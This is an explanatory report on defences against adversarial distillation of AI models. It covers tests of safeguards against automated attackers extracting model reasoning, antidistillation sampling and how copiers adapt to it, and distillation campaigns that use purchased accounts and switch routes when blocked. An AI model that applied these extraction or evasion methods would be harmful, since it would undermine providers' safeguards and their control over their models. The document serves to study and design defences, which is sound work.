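OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The attacks came from six models and adapted to the system's responses, so this was a harder test than many in academic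 papers. But OpenAI ran it itself, and human attackers with months to work may find something the automated ones missed.

An attacker who can keep trying for free may accept a low success rate. If attempts were independent, a rate of 0.2% would mean about one success in every 500 tries. Limits on repeated attempts therefore matter as much as the classifier. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, according to KultureGeek. In the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, this charge raises the cost of a flagged query, and a ban raises it further. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

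### Altered responses

A provider can also answer a suspected distiller but make the answer less useful for training. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend doing this with subtle alterations. They also say the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of the data they collect, which would help them notice such alterations.

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a well-known method that changes a model's written reasoning so that a copy trained on it performs worse. They used small models and mathematics problems, and altered the reasoning at three strengths, which reduced the original model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The copies also did worse. The researchers then trained each copy further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The copies made from the two weaker alterations almost caught up with a copy made from unaltered reasoning,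 and did better than a model trained only by reinforcement learning, so the altered data was still useful. The damage from the strongest alteration lasted, mainly because the original model's answers had become so bad.

Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would probably not accept even a 10% loss of performance. They did not have the computing power to repeat the further training on copies with more than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that rival companies build. But a company that can run a large distillation campaign can presumably also afford reinforcement learning, which earlier tests of these defences did not include.

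The same paper raises a problem for defences that hide reasoning, because most providers still show customers a summary of it. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after further training, copies made with the help of summaries and answers improved about as much as copies made from full reasoning. If that holds for large models, a 99% drop in extracted reasoning could reduce a distiller's benefit by much less than 99%. OpenAI's own study of cybersecurity skills partly supports this finding. OKDiario reports that, after reinforcement learning, a model trained on exact reasoning did worse than one trained on summaries, except when both could use the largest amount of computing tested, where it did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous skills.

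Copiers can also adapt to an alteration. In one comparison in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a copy that adapted to the defence scored 11.9 percentage points higher than one that did not, and the difference was 7.7 points against another defence. The paper recommends judging these defences by the quality of the reasoning for human readers and the cost of producing it, as well as by the accuracy of the original and the copy.

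*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) proposes a newer way to alter reasoning. The paper does not test the method against copiers who paraphrase the reasoning or keep only the parts that pass a check, and it warns that strong alterations could make reasoning harder to read and reduce users' trust. It treats the method as an addition to access controls and monitoring.

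If the provider alters only the answers to suspicious accounts, most customers avoid these drawbacks. But the method then works only as well as the detector that chooses the accounts, and would do little against a relay it misses. An innocent customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without warning, as with the false labels that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' detector returns.

### What ordinary attackers do

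Attackers on other systems often seem to use simpler methods than those researchers study. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a position paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry, makes this argument. Many research attacks depend on gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect a model's output. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify a real attacker who used gradients to construct an attack.

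*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point three years later about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders usually cannot query these systems or see their internals, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust them freely. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are blind changes made without queries or knowledge of the model. A stateful detector would have no search to detect in such attacks.

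A finished adversarial example doesn't show how its maker found it, and a transfer attack calculates its gradients offline, where the target's owner sees nothing. A lack of known cases could therefore mean either that such attacks are rare or that defenders cannot recognise them. Intrusion detectors are harder to probe than chatbots, which answer anyone with an account.

The distillation campaigns partly fit Apruzzese's description. They used fixed prompts and thousands of purchased accounts, which have little in common with the masked queries of covert learning. But the operators reacted quickly to defences. Z.ai allegedly began with Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and moved to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when Anthropic strengthened Fable's protection. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A detector that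 catches today's fixed prompt may therefore soon stop working.

### Costs to legitimate users

Stricter checks also affect honest students, security researchers and start-ups, who use the same programmes as the fraudulent accounts. KultureGeek reports that some customers had to change their software because of Anthropic's new limits on stored reasoning. Customers may be charged for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

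Defences cost providers money too. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. This suggests that the company trusts its detection, although this figure also comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times. Even with a rate that low, most blocked requests can come from innocent customers if little of the traffic is hostile. At a rate of 0.1% per request, a service that receives 300 million benign requests a day would wrongly block 300,000 of them. If the classifier also caught every attack, about 91% of blocked requests would be hostile during a campaign of three million requests a day, the peak attributed to Alibaba. If the defences then cut hostile traffic by 99%, the classifier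 would catch only 30,000 attacks a day but still wrongly block 300,000 requests, so about 91% of blocked requests would come from innocent customers.
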